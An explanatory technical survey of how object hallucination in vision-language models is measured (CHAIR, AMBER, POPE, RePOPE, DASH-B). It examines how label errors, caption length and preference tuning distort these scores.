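For the captioning part, each model receives the prompt "Describe this image." Software extracts the nouns from the response and keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's annotations. If $R$ stands for the objects in the response and $A$ for the objects annotated in the image, the two main measures are

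$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|},\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

Cover is AMBER's version of object recall. AMBER also reports Hal, the share of responses with at least one invented object, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent from the image but easy to imagine there.

AMBER calculates CHAIR for each response and averages the results, whereas the original CHAIRi pools object mentions across all responses. The tests also use different images and object classes, so their scores are hard to compare. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR score of 7.5% on AMBER, about half its CHAIRi on COCO. Its coverage is also much lower on AMBER (51.8%, compared with 80.5% on COCO).

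The measures can also rank models differently within AMBER. Of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR score (4.6%) and the highest Cover (67.1%). Yet 30.7% of its responses contained an invented object (Hal), compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, which covered only 49.4% of the objects. A response that names more objects has more chances to name a wrong one, so thoroughness raises a model's Hal score more than its CHAIR score.

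### How noisy are the counts?

Rohrbach and colleagues compared CHAIR with crowdworkers' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, which rose to 0.32 when $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$ was added to it. CHAIR therefore contributed some information, but the workers rated captions by general preference, so the comparison does not show how accurately CHAIR finds hallucinations.

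Amirloo and colleagues later examined captions scored with the original CHAIR and with Object HalBench, and found both tests "significantly noisy". They show captions in which the tests caught some invented objects but missed others. In their experiments, better models did not always get better scores, and they concluded that a better CHAIR score depends strongly on which kinds of hallucination the test can detect. They reported object recall instead.

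Their evidence consists of examples, with no error rate. Object recall is also a poor substitute because it does not count errors. One model that Amirloo and colleagues trained raised recall from 68.1% to 77.5%, but its score on MMHal-Bench, where higher is better, fell from 2.95 to 2.25.

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, did put numbers on some of the errors. They looked for three kinds of false alarm in the official script's results:

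- the colour orange, which counts as the fruit
- the words "seated" and "tied", which count as a chair and a necktie
- objects in negations, such as "no dog"

In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images, 9 of 431 supposed hallucinations (2%) were false alarms of these kinds, compared with 127 of 440 (29%) in captions from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The newer model's captions were more than three times as long, which may partly explain the difference. The table shows how the false alarms affect a comparison of the two models. The last two rows follow from Wang and Lai's counts of real and invented objects.

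| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs, official script | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| CHAIRs without the false alarms | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| CHAIRi, official script | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| CHAIRi without the false alarms | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Each object counted once, official script | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Each object counted once, without the false alarms | 25.5% | 20.5% |

According to the official CHAIRs, the newer model hallucinates more. Without the false alarms, it hallucinates less.

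False alarms distort the official count more as models improve. Wang and Lai also tested a method that has the model check each object as it writes. At the strictest setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, the official count fell from 440 to 137, but 123 of those 137 were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, the count fell from 313 to 14, a reduction of 96%, compared with 69% in the official count.

These false alarms probably do not explain the large gaps in the comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Many of those studies tuned LLaVA-1.5, for which the three kinds made up only 2% of the count. False alarms should also affect two tuned models about equally when the models share a base model and a writing style. The hallucinations that the tests miss are a more serious uncertainty, because Wang and Lai did not count them.

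### Errors that object counts miss

Some of the missed hallucinations are objects outside the vocabulary, like the lamp. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure without a fixed list. According to the survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a language model extracts the objects from a caption, and the measure pairs them with reference objects similar in meaning. The measure covers more objects but still leaves out other kinds of error.

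CHAIR does not detect wrong counts because it checks only whether a class is present, so "three dogs" scores the same as "two dogs". *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an image with one person on the left. If the caption adds another person on the right, CHAIR does not count the second person as invented. It also does not detect wrong colours, wrong positions and unsupported guesses about people's emotions, which Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, class as contextual hallucination. AMBER tests attributes and relations, but only through yes/no questions, because a model asked for a free description may not mention them.

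These omissions are substantial, since only 41.2% of the human corrections in RLHF-V concerned objects. CHAIR and Object HalBench could have caught at most that share, because some of the invented objects may have been outside COCO's 80 classes.

Human checks can also reverse a ranking. The RLHF-V paper reports results for LRV, a model trained on 400,000 instructions written by GPT-4 and designed to give short responses. On Object HalBench, 32.3% of LRV's responses contained an invented object, compared with 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5. On MHumanEval, however, people found hallucinations of some kind in 82.9% of LRV's responses and 61.0% of LLaVA-1.5's. For objects alone, the rates were 43.2% and 30.8%. Some disagreement is unsurprising because MHumanEval includes many short questions as well as descriptions, but LRV's better Object HalBench score did not mean that it hallucinated less overall.

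The choice of test can therefore favour either human or AI feedback. RLHF-V's annotators correct the positions and numbers of objects as well as removing invented ones, but CHAIR counts only invented objects. A labeller that caught only invented objects could therefore produce a model with an equally good CHAIR score.

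## Do tuned models make fewer mistakes or say less?

A tuned model can lower its CHAIR rates by making fewer mistakes about the objects it names, or by naming fewer objects. Suppose that each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. If every caption names $n$ objects, the expected CHAIRs (the share of captions with at least one invented object) is $1-0.95^n$, or 18.5% for 4 objects and 46% for 12. The rate is about two and a half times as high for the longer captions, even though the model is equally reliable per object.

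Its CHAIRi (the share of object mentions that are invented) would be 5% either way. Real models, however, make more errors towards the end of a caption. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Hansang Lee made LLaVA-1.5-7B stop after an average of 52 words instead of 90, and CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to 7.7%. Lee's counts imply that about a quarter of the object mentions in the discarded text were invented. Stopping early therefore improves both rates, and neither penalizes omissions. *THRONE* (2024) also criticizes CHAIRi because short, incomplete captions can score well.

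Tuning can improve one rate and worsen the other. Lee found that POVID, which learned from answers with added errors, wrote captions 7 words longer than the base model's. Its CHAIRi was slightly lower (13.7% vs. 14.4%), but its CHAIRs was much higher (58.0% vs. 47.2%).

### Fewer objects in captions of similar length

Lee's main experiment compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public models tuned from it: RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO. CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on CHAIR itself. Each model described the same 500 COCO images in detail, always choosing the most likely next token.

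| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | Different objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four tuned models had lower hallucination rates, but they missed more real objects. Recall fell by 12 to 15 points for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, and by 4 points for HA-DPO. The captions stayed long, and RLAIF-V's were slightly longer than the base model's but named about one fewer object, so one could not detect the missing objects from word counts alone.

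The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of named objects that are real), did not clearly improve for any model. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 4.0. On a second set of 500 COCO images, CSR's F1 was 2 points below the base model's. Accuracy may still have improved, because a flat F1 means only that the gain in precision and the loss of recall roughly cancelled out under F1's weighting of the two.

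Methods that change how a model generates text without changing its weights have the same side effect. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods. The ones that lowered hallucination rates also lowered object recall, coverage or the level of detail.

### Stopping the base model early

To separate accuracy from thoroughness, Lee compared the models at equal recall. At every step, a vision-language model gives a score to a special token that ends the caption. Adding a constant to that score makes the model stop sooner, so it names fewer objects. Lee chose the constant that brought the base model's recall down to a tuned model's, using half of the images to choose it and the other half for the comparison. The tuned model's remaining advantage is

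$$\text{gain at equal recall}=\text{CHAIR}_i(\text{base model, stopped early})-\text{CHAIR}_i(\text{tuned model}).$$

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from the base model's 14.4% to 3.4%, a gain of 11.0 points. When the base model stops generating early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi is 7.7%, so the gain at equal recall is 4.3 points. Stopping early, which requires no training, reproduces the other 6.7 points, or 61% of the full gain.

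In the table below, each arrow runs from the full CHAIRi gain to the gain at equal recall, in percentage points. The last column gives CHAIRs at equal recall on the first set of images.

| Model | First 500 images | Second 500 images | CHAIRs: tuned / base stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 → 4.3 | 11.9 → 5.0 | 14.8% / 22.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 → 2.4 | 11.8 → 4.6 | 14.0% / 18.6% |
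| CSR | 8.9 → 1.3 | 9.6 → 2.5 | 21.0% / 20.0% |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 → −1.5 | 4.2 → 1.1 | 38.6% / 34.6% |

Early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO kept a gain clearly above zero on both sets of images, while HA-DPO kept no measurable gain on either.

CSR's remaining gain on CHAIRi is doubtful. At equal recall, its captions were no less likely than the base model's to contain an invented object. They averaged more object mentions (6.2 per caption, compared with 4.3), but because recall was equal, the extra mentions cannot have added real objects overall. Repeating real objects lowers CHAIRi without making a caption more accurate.

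On AMBER, comparing models at equal coverage reduces CHAIR-DPO's improvement from 4.4 points to 1.6 and eliminates CSR's 3.1-point improvement. RLAIF-V's improvement falls only from 4.5 points to 3.6, because its coverage was less than 2 points below the base model's.

Another of Lee's tests suggests that RLAIF-V did become better at telling real objects from invented ones. Lee gave each tuned model the base model's captions and measured how much tuning had changed the probability of each object word. RLAIF-V's tuning had made words for real objects about 15 times less likely on average (geometric mean), and words for invented objects about 1,000 times less likely. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee replaced the image with an unrelated one, so it depended mostly on what was in the picture. CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO showed a much smaller difference, which was no larger with the right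 image than with the wrong one. RLAIF-V therefore seems to have become less likely to name any object, and much less likely to name one that isn't there.

### Bringing the missing objects back

Making the tuned models write longer captions restored little of their lost recall, which suggests that they hadn't only learned to stop early. Lee lengthened the captions by lowering the score of the end-of-caption token. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the model recovered only 9% of its lost recall before many captions reached the 512-token limit. CSR recovered 4% and RLAIF-V 2%. About 95% of the added object mentions were of objects the caption had already named. In one case, RLAIF-V added a sentence about "a lovely moment between a bride and groom" to a caption that already mentioned people and the cake. At the settings that brought their recall closest to the base model's,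 the three models remained 11 to 14 points below it.

HA-DPO had lost less recall and did return to the base model's level, although 61% of its captions then reached the length limit. Its CHAIRi was still 1.7 points better than the base model's, but 83% of its object mentions were repeats. The advantage disappeared when Lee counted each object once per caption.

The base model's caption of an image named about half of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. Lee used this to restore them:

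1. Find the objects that the base model's caption names and the tuned model's does not.
2. Keep those to which the base model gave a high enough probability when it first mentioned them.
3. Add a sentence for each to the tuned model's caption, such as "There is also a handbag in the image."

Lee chose the probability threshold on the first 500 images and applied it unchanged to the second 500. Recall rose to within one point of the base model's, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. With each object counted once per caption, 26.9% of the objects in the base model's captions were invented. Applying the threshold raised this figure from 8.4% to 21.6% for RLAIF-V, from 7.6% to 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO, and from 12.2% to 25.8% for CSR.

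These figures still slightly overstate the tuned models' advantage, because their recall remained just below the base model's. When Lee stopped the base model early to match the tuned models, only RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage, of about 3 points. But more than half of the restored objects were wrong. The method does not check them against the image, and a method that did might preserve more of the gain.

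### How preference pairs teach brevity

DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, including the token that ends each one. Suppose the preferred response in a pair ends after three sentences, while the rejected response continues, and the model has a 20% chance of stopping at that point. If training raises the chance to 40%, the preferred response becomes twice as likely. The rejected one becomes a quarter less likely, because the chance of continuing falls from 80% to 60%. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.65, although the model has learned nothing about the image. If the preferred response is the shorter one in most of a dataset's pairs, the same change lowers the loss for most of them.

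Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of shortening in *When Prompts Override Vision*. They had Qwen2-VL-7B write both descriptions in each preference pair and steered one of them with a hint about which objects were present or absent. The preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these descriptions alone made the model's captions over 70% shorter.

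Two methods made the lengths nearly equal. One was to give a hint for both descriptions, a correct one for the preferred description and an incorrect one for the rejected description, which produced averages of 106 and 103 tokens. The other was to take a finished description, replace one sentence with a claim about an absent object, and let the model continue from there, which produced averages of 173 and 172 tokens. Models trained on either kind of pair wrote longer captions than the model trained on the unbalanced pairs.

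The source of the preferred responses can have the same effect. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) used COCO's short reference captions as preferred responses and LLaVA's own hallucinated captions as rejected ones. It also lowered the scores of object words whenever the model's attention to the image was low. CHAIRs fell from 37% to 23%, but captions shrank from 61 to 30 words and recall fell from 78% to 70%. The preference pairs caused the shortening, since captions averaged 62 words with the score adjustment alone.

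Preference training can also make responses longer, which is why Sun and colleagues added a length penalty when they trained LLaVA-RLHF. If one model learns from human feedback to write longer responses and another learns from AI feedback to write shorter ones, the second will score better on CHAIRs even when both sets of labels are equally accurate.

It is hard to predict from the scoring rule whether tuning will make captions longer or shorter. Adding a sentence to a response never lowers its CSR score, yet Lee found that the CSR-tuned model's captions were 15 words shorter than the base model's. Researchers need to measure the lengths of both the responses in the preference pairs and the resulting captions.

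### Balancing the pairs

Yu and colleagues anticipated the problem and balanced the response lengths in RLAIF-V's preference pairs. Lee's measurements suggest that this kept captions from getting shorter, since RLAIF-V's were slightly longer than the base model's, but it did not preserve coverage.

The scoring rule probably explains why, since it gives no credit for true claims and ignores opinions. Suppose two responses are the same length. The first makes ten claims, two of them wrong. The second makes five claims, one of them wrong, and fills the rest with remarks about the atmosphere. The second scores better, although both have the same error rate and the first makes twice as many true claims.

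Yu and colleagues also corrected for length when choosing among several responses from a finished model. A model trained with DPO can score responses by how much likelier they have become since training began. In the notation of the DPO formula, this score is $\beta\log\rho(y)$, which adds up a contribution from every token and can favour short responses. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ turns the sum into an average:

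$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\rho(y).$$

They tested this by using the larger RLAIF-V model to pick the best of 64 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the division and 3.9 words longer with it. The method uses the division only to choose among finished responses, not in training, so it cannot explain or prevent the lower recall that Lee measured in RLAIF-V's ordinary captions.

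Balancing the number of claims addresses coverage more directly. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to RLAIF-V. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B check its own captions by answering short yes/no questions about the objects in them. They tuned one version of the model on pairs ranked only by the number of "no" answers. For another version, they also required the preferred response to make at least as many claims as the rejected one. The table shows the results on AMBER.

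| Model | Object coverage | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Ranked by "no" answers only | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Also required as many claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

Han and colleagues kept the simpler ranking because the extra requirement raised the hallucination rate so much. The requirement also removed 53% of the pairs, which may account for part of the increase. But the version that had to make as many claims still covered more objects than the base model, and fewer of its captions contained an invented object. Tuning can therefore reduce mistakes without making a model say less. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the base model's hallucination rate as 29.4%.

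### Fixed budgets, equal length and equal recall

Many papers try to control for length by giving every model the same token limit. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), for example, uses limits of 64 and 512 tokens, and *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses 512. A 512-token limit has little effect on a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose detailed captions average about 90 words. Even when a limit cuts off one model's captions, another can still stop well before reaching it.

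Sandhu and colleagues compared their method with the base model at several token limits. At 64 tokens, their method reduced CHAIRs from 28.0% to 21.5%, a 23% relative reduction. At 128 tokens, it reduced CHAIRs from 51.3% to 21.5%, a 58% relative reduction. They concluded that shorter output could not explain the whole reduction, but acknowledged that their method still wrote shorter captions within each limit. At 128 tokens, its captions averaged 44 words, compared with 84 for the base model.

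With a 64-token limit, the base model averaged 50 words, close to the tuned model's 44 with a 128-token limit. The difference between these two runs is 6.5 points in CHAIRs and 1.5 points in CHAIRi, compared with 30 and 9 when both models have the 128-token limit. Most of the apparent improvement at 128 tokens could therefore come from the base model writing more text.

Matching caption length rules out shorter captions as the reason tuned models make fewer mistakes, but a model can still name fewer objects in the same number of words. Lee stopped the base model early to match each tuned model's caption length, which reproduced at most 24% of the gain for any of the four models and none of it for RLAIF-V. By this control alone, most of the gain would seem to come from tuning. Stopping the base model early to match recall instead reproduced 61% to 86% of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and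 CSR on the same images.

Equal recall is the most informative of these controls for CHAIR, because any remaining difference in scores can't be explained by a loss of annotated objects. Even at equal recall, the tuned models' captions in Lee's comparison were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's shortened ones and mentioned objects more often. CHAIRi therefore needs to be read together with CHAIRs or with a rate that counts each object once. Recall also covers only annotated objects, so a model could leave out colours, positions or objects outside COCO's 80 classes without lowering its recall.

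The result also depends on how the researcher shortens the base model's captions. When Lee asked the base model to describe the images briefly, its CHAIRi was 11.5% and its recall 79.0%. Both figures are better than HA-DPO's and required no training. Early stopping gave a CHAIRi of about 13.2% at the same recall, so the gains that remained in Lee's comparison might be smaller against a base model with a better prompt. Lee also used only one base model and one main prompt.

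None of the four models in Lee's main comparison was trained on human preferences or corrections, so the results do not show how much brevity contributes to the scores of models trained on human feedback. Han and colleagues do report AMBER results for the smaller version of LLaVA-RLHF, which has nearly the same coverage as RLAIF-V (51.8% versus 51.4%). On AMBER's CHAIR measure, LLaVA-RLHF scored 9.1% and RLAIF-V 3.0%. Naming fewer objects cannot explain that gap, but the two models differ in many ways besides the labeller.

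## How does POPE work, and how accurate are its labels?

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of yes-or-no questions about whether specific objects are in an image. A model therefore can't improve its score by leaving objects out of its captions, as it can on CHAIR. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, partly because CHAIR scores depended so much on the prompt. LLaVA's CHAIRi was 10.5% when they asked it for a short caption and 18.8% when they asked for a brief description.

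### How the questions are made

POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, each with several annotated objects. There are six questions about each photograph, all in the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Three ask about objects in COCO's annotations, so the correct answer should be yes. The other three ask about objects that the annotations do not list, so it should be no. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

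- The random version picks any three of the unlisted classes.
- The popular version picks the three unlisted classes that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the three unlisted classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a snowboarder, it might ask about skis.

Each of the three versions has 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 yes questions. A wrong label on a yes question therefore counts three times in an average over the versions.

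Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers agree with its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned only five of them. It answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned. InstructBLIP's answers never conflicted with its captions.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

POPE treats yes as the positive answer. A true positive (TP) is a yes to a yes question, and a false positive (FP) is a yes to a no question, which is a hallucination if the label is right. A true negative (TN) is a no to a no question, and a false negative (FN) is a no to a yes question. The scores are

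$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here is how two invented models might answer questions about the photograph of two dogs by a sofa:

| Object in the question | POPE label | Model A | Model B |
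|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes | yes |
| couch | yes | yes | yes |
| book | yes | no | yes |
| chair | no | no | yes |
| TV | no | no | no |
| remote control | no | no | no |

Each model makes one mistake, so both have an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. Model A wrongly answers "no" about the book, which gives it a precision of 2/2, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 4/5, or 80%. Model B wrongly answers "yes" about the chair, which gives it a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/3 and an F1 of 6/7, or 86%.

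Model B scores higher although it is the one that hallucinated. F1 does not count true negatives, so when two models make the same number of mistakes, the one that answers yes more often gets the higher F1. This is awkward for a hallucination test, and Li and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main measure.

A model that always answers yes on POPE has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA was close to this in 2023, with yes rates of 95% to 99%. A model that answers yes this often will get about the same F1 however the question is worded. This undermines Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% when they reworded the question in four ways.

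The answers themselves are short, although *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which researchers read them from a model.

### A plateau below 90%

POPE scores rose quickly after 2023 and then converged. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues found that most of their tuned models scored between 86% and 88%, even when they improved on other tests. They checked 100 answers that had been marked wrong and found that the POPE label was incorrect or disputable in about 20. In one case, the label for a question about a car was "no", but the picture showed a vehicle that people would call a car in some countries and a truck in others.

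If a model scores 87% and a fifth of its apparent errors are correct answers, its true score is nearly 90%. Amirloo and colleagues thought good models might score above 90% without the faulty questions, but they left the relabelling to others.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, made an early corrected version of POPE. They fixed wrong labels, such as a plate labeled as a bowl or a computer monitor labeled as a TV. They also removed questions that even people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

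Checking only the answers marked wrong misses faulty labels that match the model's answer. If the photograph shows a scooter but the label says there is a motorcycle, POPE marks a "yes" from the model as correct, so the check skips it.

### Relabelling every image

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) therefore relabelled the questions for all 500 images. Two people agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

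| POPE's labels | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (same in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. COCO's annotators had marked parsley as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve things that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. These oversights are rarer in the random version because a randomly chosen object is unlikely to be in the picture. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. COCO's annotators were inconsistent about these, so Neuhaus and Hein removed them.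 They corrected the remaining labels and called the result RePOPE.

The errors largely explain the plateau. Averaged over yes and no questions, 5.5% of the labels are wrong and about 9% are ambiguous. A model that identified every object correctly would lose 5.5 points on the wrong labels. If its answers also differed from half of the ambiguous labels, it would score about 90%. The best of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored 90.5% on the old labels.

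The best accuracy on the new labels was 94.9%. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT, from the same series as Amirloo and colleagues' base model, scored 92.0%, up from 88.8%, so their guess about passing 90% was right.

### Why the errors favour models that say yes

Suppose the "book" in the photograph of the dogs is really a wooden box. Then all six of Model A's answers are correct, including its "no" for the book, and Model B hallucinated both a book and a chair. Correcting this one label raises A's F1 from 80% to 100% and lowers B's from 86% to 67%.

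A wrong label in POPE rewards a model for giving the same wrong answer. Each version of POPE has about 140 wrong yes labels but, on average, only about 25 wrong no labels, so a model that leans towards yes gains more from the mistakes than it loses. This adds to the advantage it already has from F1.

In the random version, InternVL2.5-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, had 60 false positives on the old labels and 111 on the new ones. The increase comes from yes answers that POPE had counted as correct. False positives nearly doubled for most of the other models too, so the original random version had missed about half of their invented objects.

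The table shows how the correction changed the ranking of the 17 models, using averages over the three versions.

| Model | Yes rate on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
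| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B took the lead. The top four models had been within half a point of each other on the old labels, so small changes in score could reorder them. The new gaps are wider, with almost three points between Ovis2-4B and InternVL2.5-26B. The model with the highest yes rate, a preference-tuned version of InternVL2.5-26B, dropped from 11th to last and was the only model whose F1 fell.

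F1 alone cannot explain the change in ranking, because InternVL2.5-26B also fell from third to about thirteenth by accuracy, which counts correct "no" answers. But accuracy is harder to interpret on RePOPE, because only about 43% of its questions have the answer "yes" after some were removed and others corrected.

Preference tuning may teach a model to say no when an object merely resembles the one in the question, and POPE would then mark some correct answers wrong because of its old labels. The published comparisons from 2023 and 2024 appeared before RePOPE, so any POPE scores in them have this bias.

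Some later studies have switched to the new labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses them for the COCO part of a larger, 27,000-question version of POPE. That version also includes images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, which RePOPE doesn't cover. Li and colleagues had labelled images from those collections with an automatic segmentation tool.

### Label errors matter more as models improve

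As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so faulty labels account for a growing share of its apparent errors. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), from the same research group, examined 137 cases in which the model PaliGemma answered "yes" to a question that POPE labels "no". The object was visible in 35 of them, and another 31 were ambiguous.

The share was even higher in *SpecLook* (2026), which examined answers that a system gave after a single look at the image. POPE marked 234 of these answers wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of them were correct, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

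Label errors affect training as well as scoring, because researchers also use a model's failures as training data. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated questions from COCO and GQA annotations, covering colours, counts and positions as well as objects, and collected the ones Qwen3-VL-8B had apparently got wrong. One of the researchers checked 100 of these apparent failures by hand and found 45 real errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous questions. Collecting failures selects for wrong labels, since a correct answer to a mislabelled question looks like a failure. Training on these mislabelled questions teaches the model to give answers that contradict the image.

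### DASH-B: the same question with harder images

Correcting the labels does not make the questions harder. Many models in the RePOPE study correctly answered more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions, and *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes POPE as a task on which models score close to the maximum. Augustin and colleagues built DASH-B, which keeps the yes/no format but uses images known to mislead models.

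1. A language model writes descriptions of scenes that might suggest an object without containing it. For some searches, an image generator turns these descriptions into pictures and adjusts them until a vision-language model says yes while a separate object detector finds nothing.
2. The descriptions and generated pictures serve as search queries for real photographs in ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images. The search keeps photographs that fool the model and in which the detector does not find the object.
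3. Only photographs that also fool two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, remain.
4. Two people confirm that the object is absent.

The search produced 1,341 photographs covering 70 objects, and Augustin and colleagues added an equal number that clearly show the object. Some of the mistakes it found are predictable, such as seeing a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in a picture of an empty mountainside. Others are strange, such as PaliGemma mistaking baobab trees for sausages.

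PaliGemma2-3B was right on 97.3% of POPE's no questions but only 40.9% of DASH-B's. The ranking of models also changed again:

| Model | F1 on RePOPE | Accuracy on DASH-B | DASH-B no questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 94.2% | 64.8% | 31.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 94.1% | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 92.9% | 68.9% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 92.8% | 75.1% | 60.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 91.3% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

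InternVL2.5-26B, which answers yes too often on POPE, was better than Ovis2-4B at rejecting absent objects here. A low error rate on COCO's 80 everyday classes is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles misleading scenes.

DASH-B has its own bias. Its photographs without the object were chosen to be difficult, while those with the object show it clearly, so a model can score higher by answering yes slightly less often. The selected images are also more likely to fool models similar to the ones used in the search. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model hallucinates on ordinary photographs.

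Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a similar disagreement with different images. They ranked 18 models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often the models hallucinated objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15). On test sets made up mostly of questions about suggested objects, the model with the lowest POPE error did 3 to 21 points worse than the best model, depending on the image collection.

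POPE's adversarial version was meant to ask misleading questions. But fewer than one in ten POPE questions is misleading by Mohammad and Younis's definition, which requires at least two closely associated objects to be in the picture. This is probably because the adversarial version counts how often objects appear together, and very common classes such as people and chairs appear with almost everything.

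## Do tuned models see better or just answer yes at a different rate?

Preference tuning can change a model's POPE score in two ways. The model may become better at telling present objects from absent ones, or it may only change how much evidence it requires before answering yes. Accuracy and F1 mix these two effects, but signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates them.

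### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the object is there. Present objects usually produce more evidence than absent ones, but the two ranges overlap. For example, a book-shaped box may look more like a book than a real book half hidden by a cushion. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for present and for absent objects, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard estimates:

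$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

- $H$ is the hit rate, the share of yes questions that the model answers with yes. It is the same as POPE's recall.
- $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of no questions that the model answers with yes.
- $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

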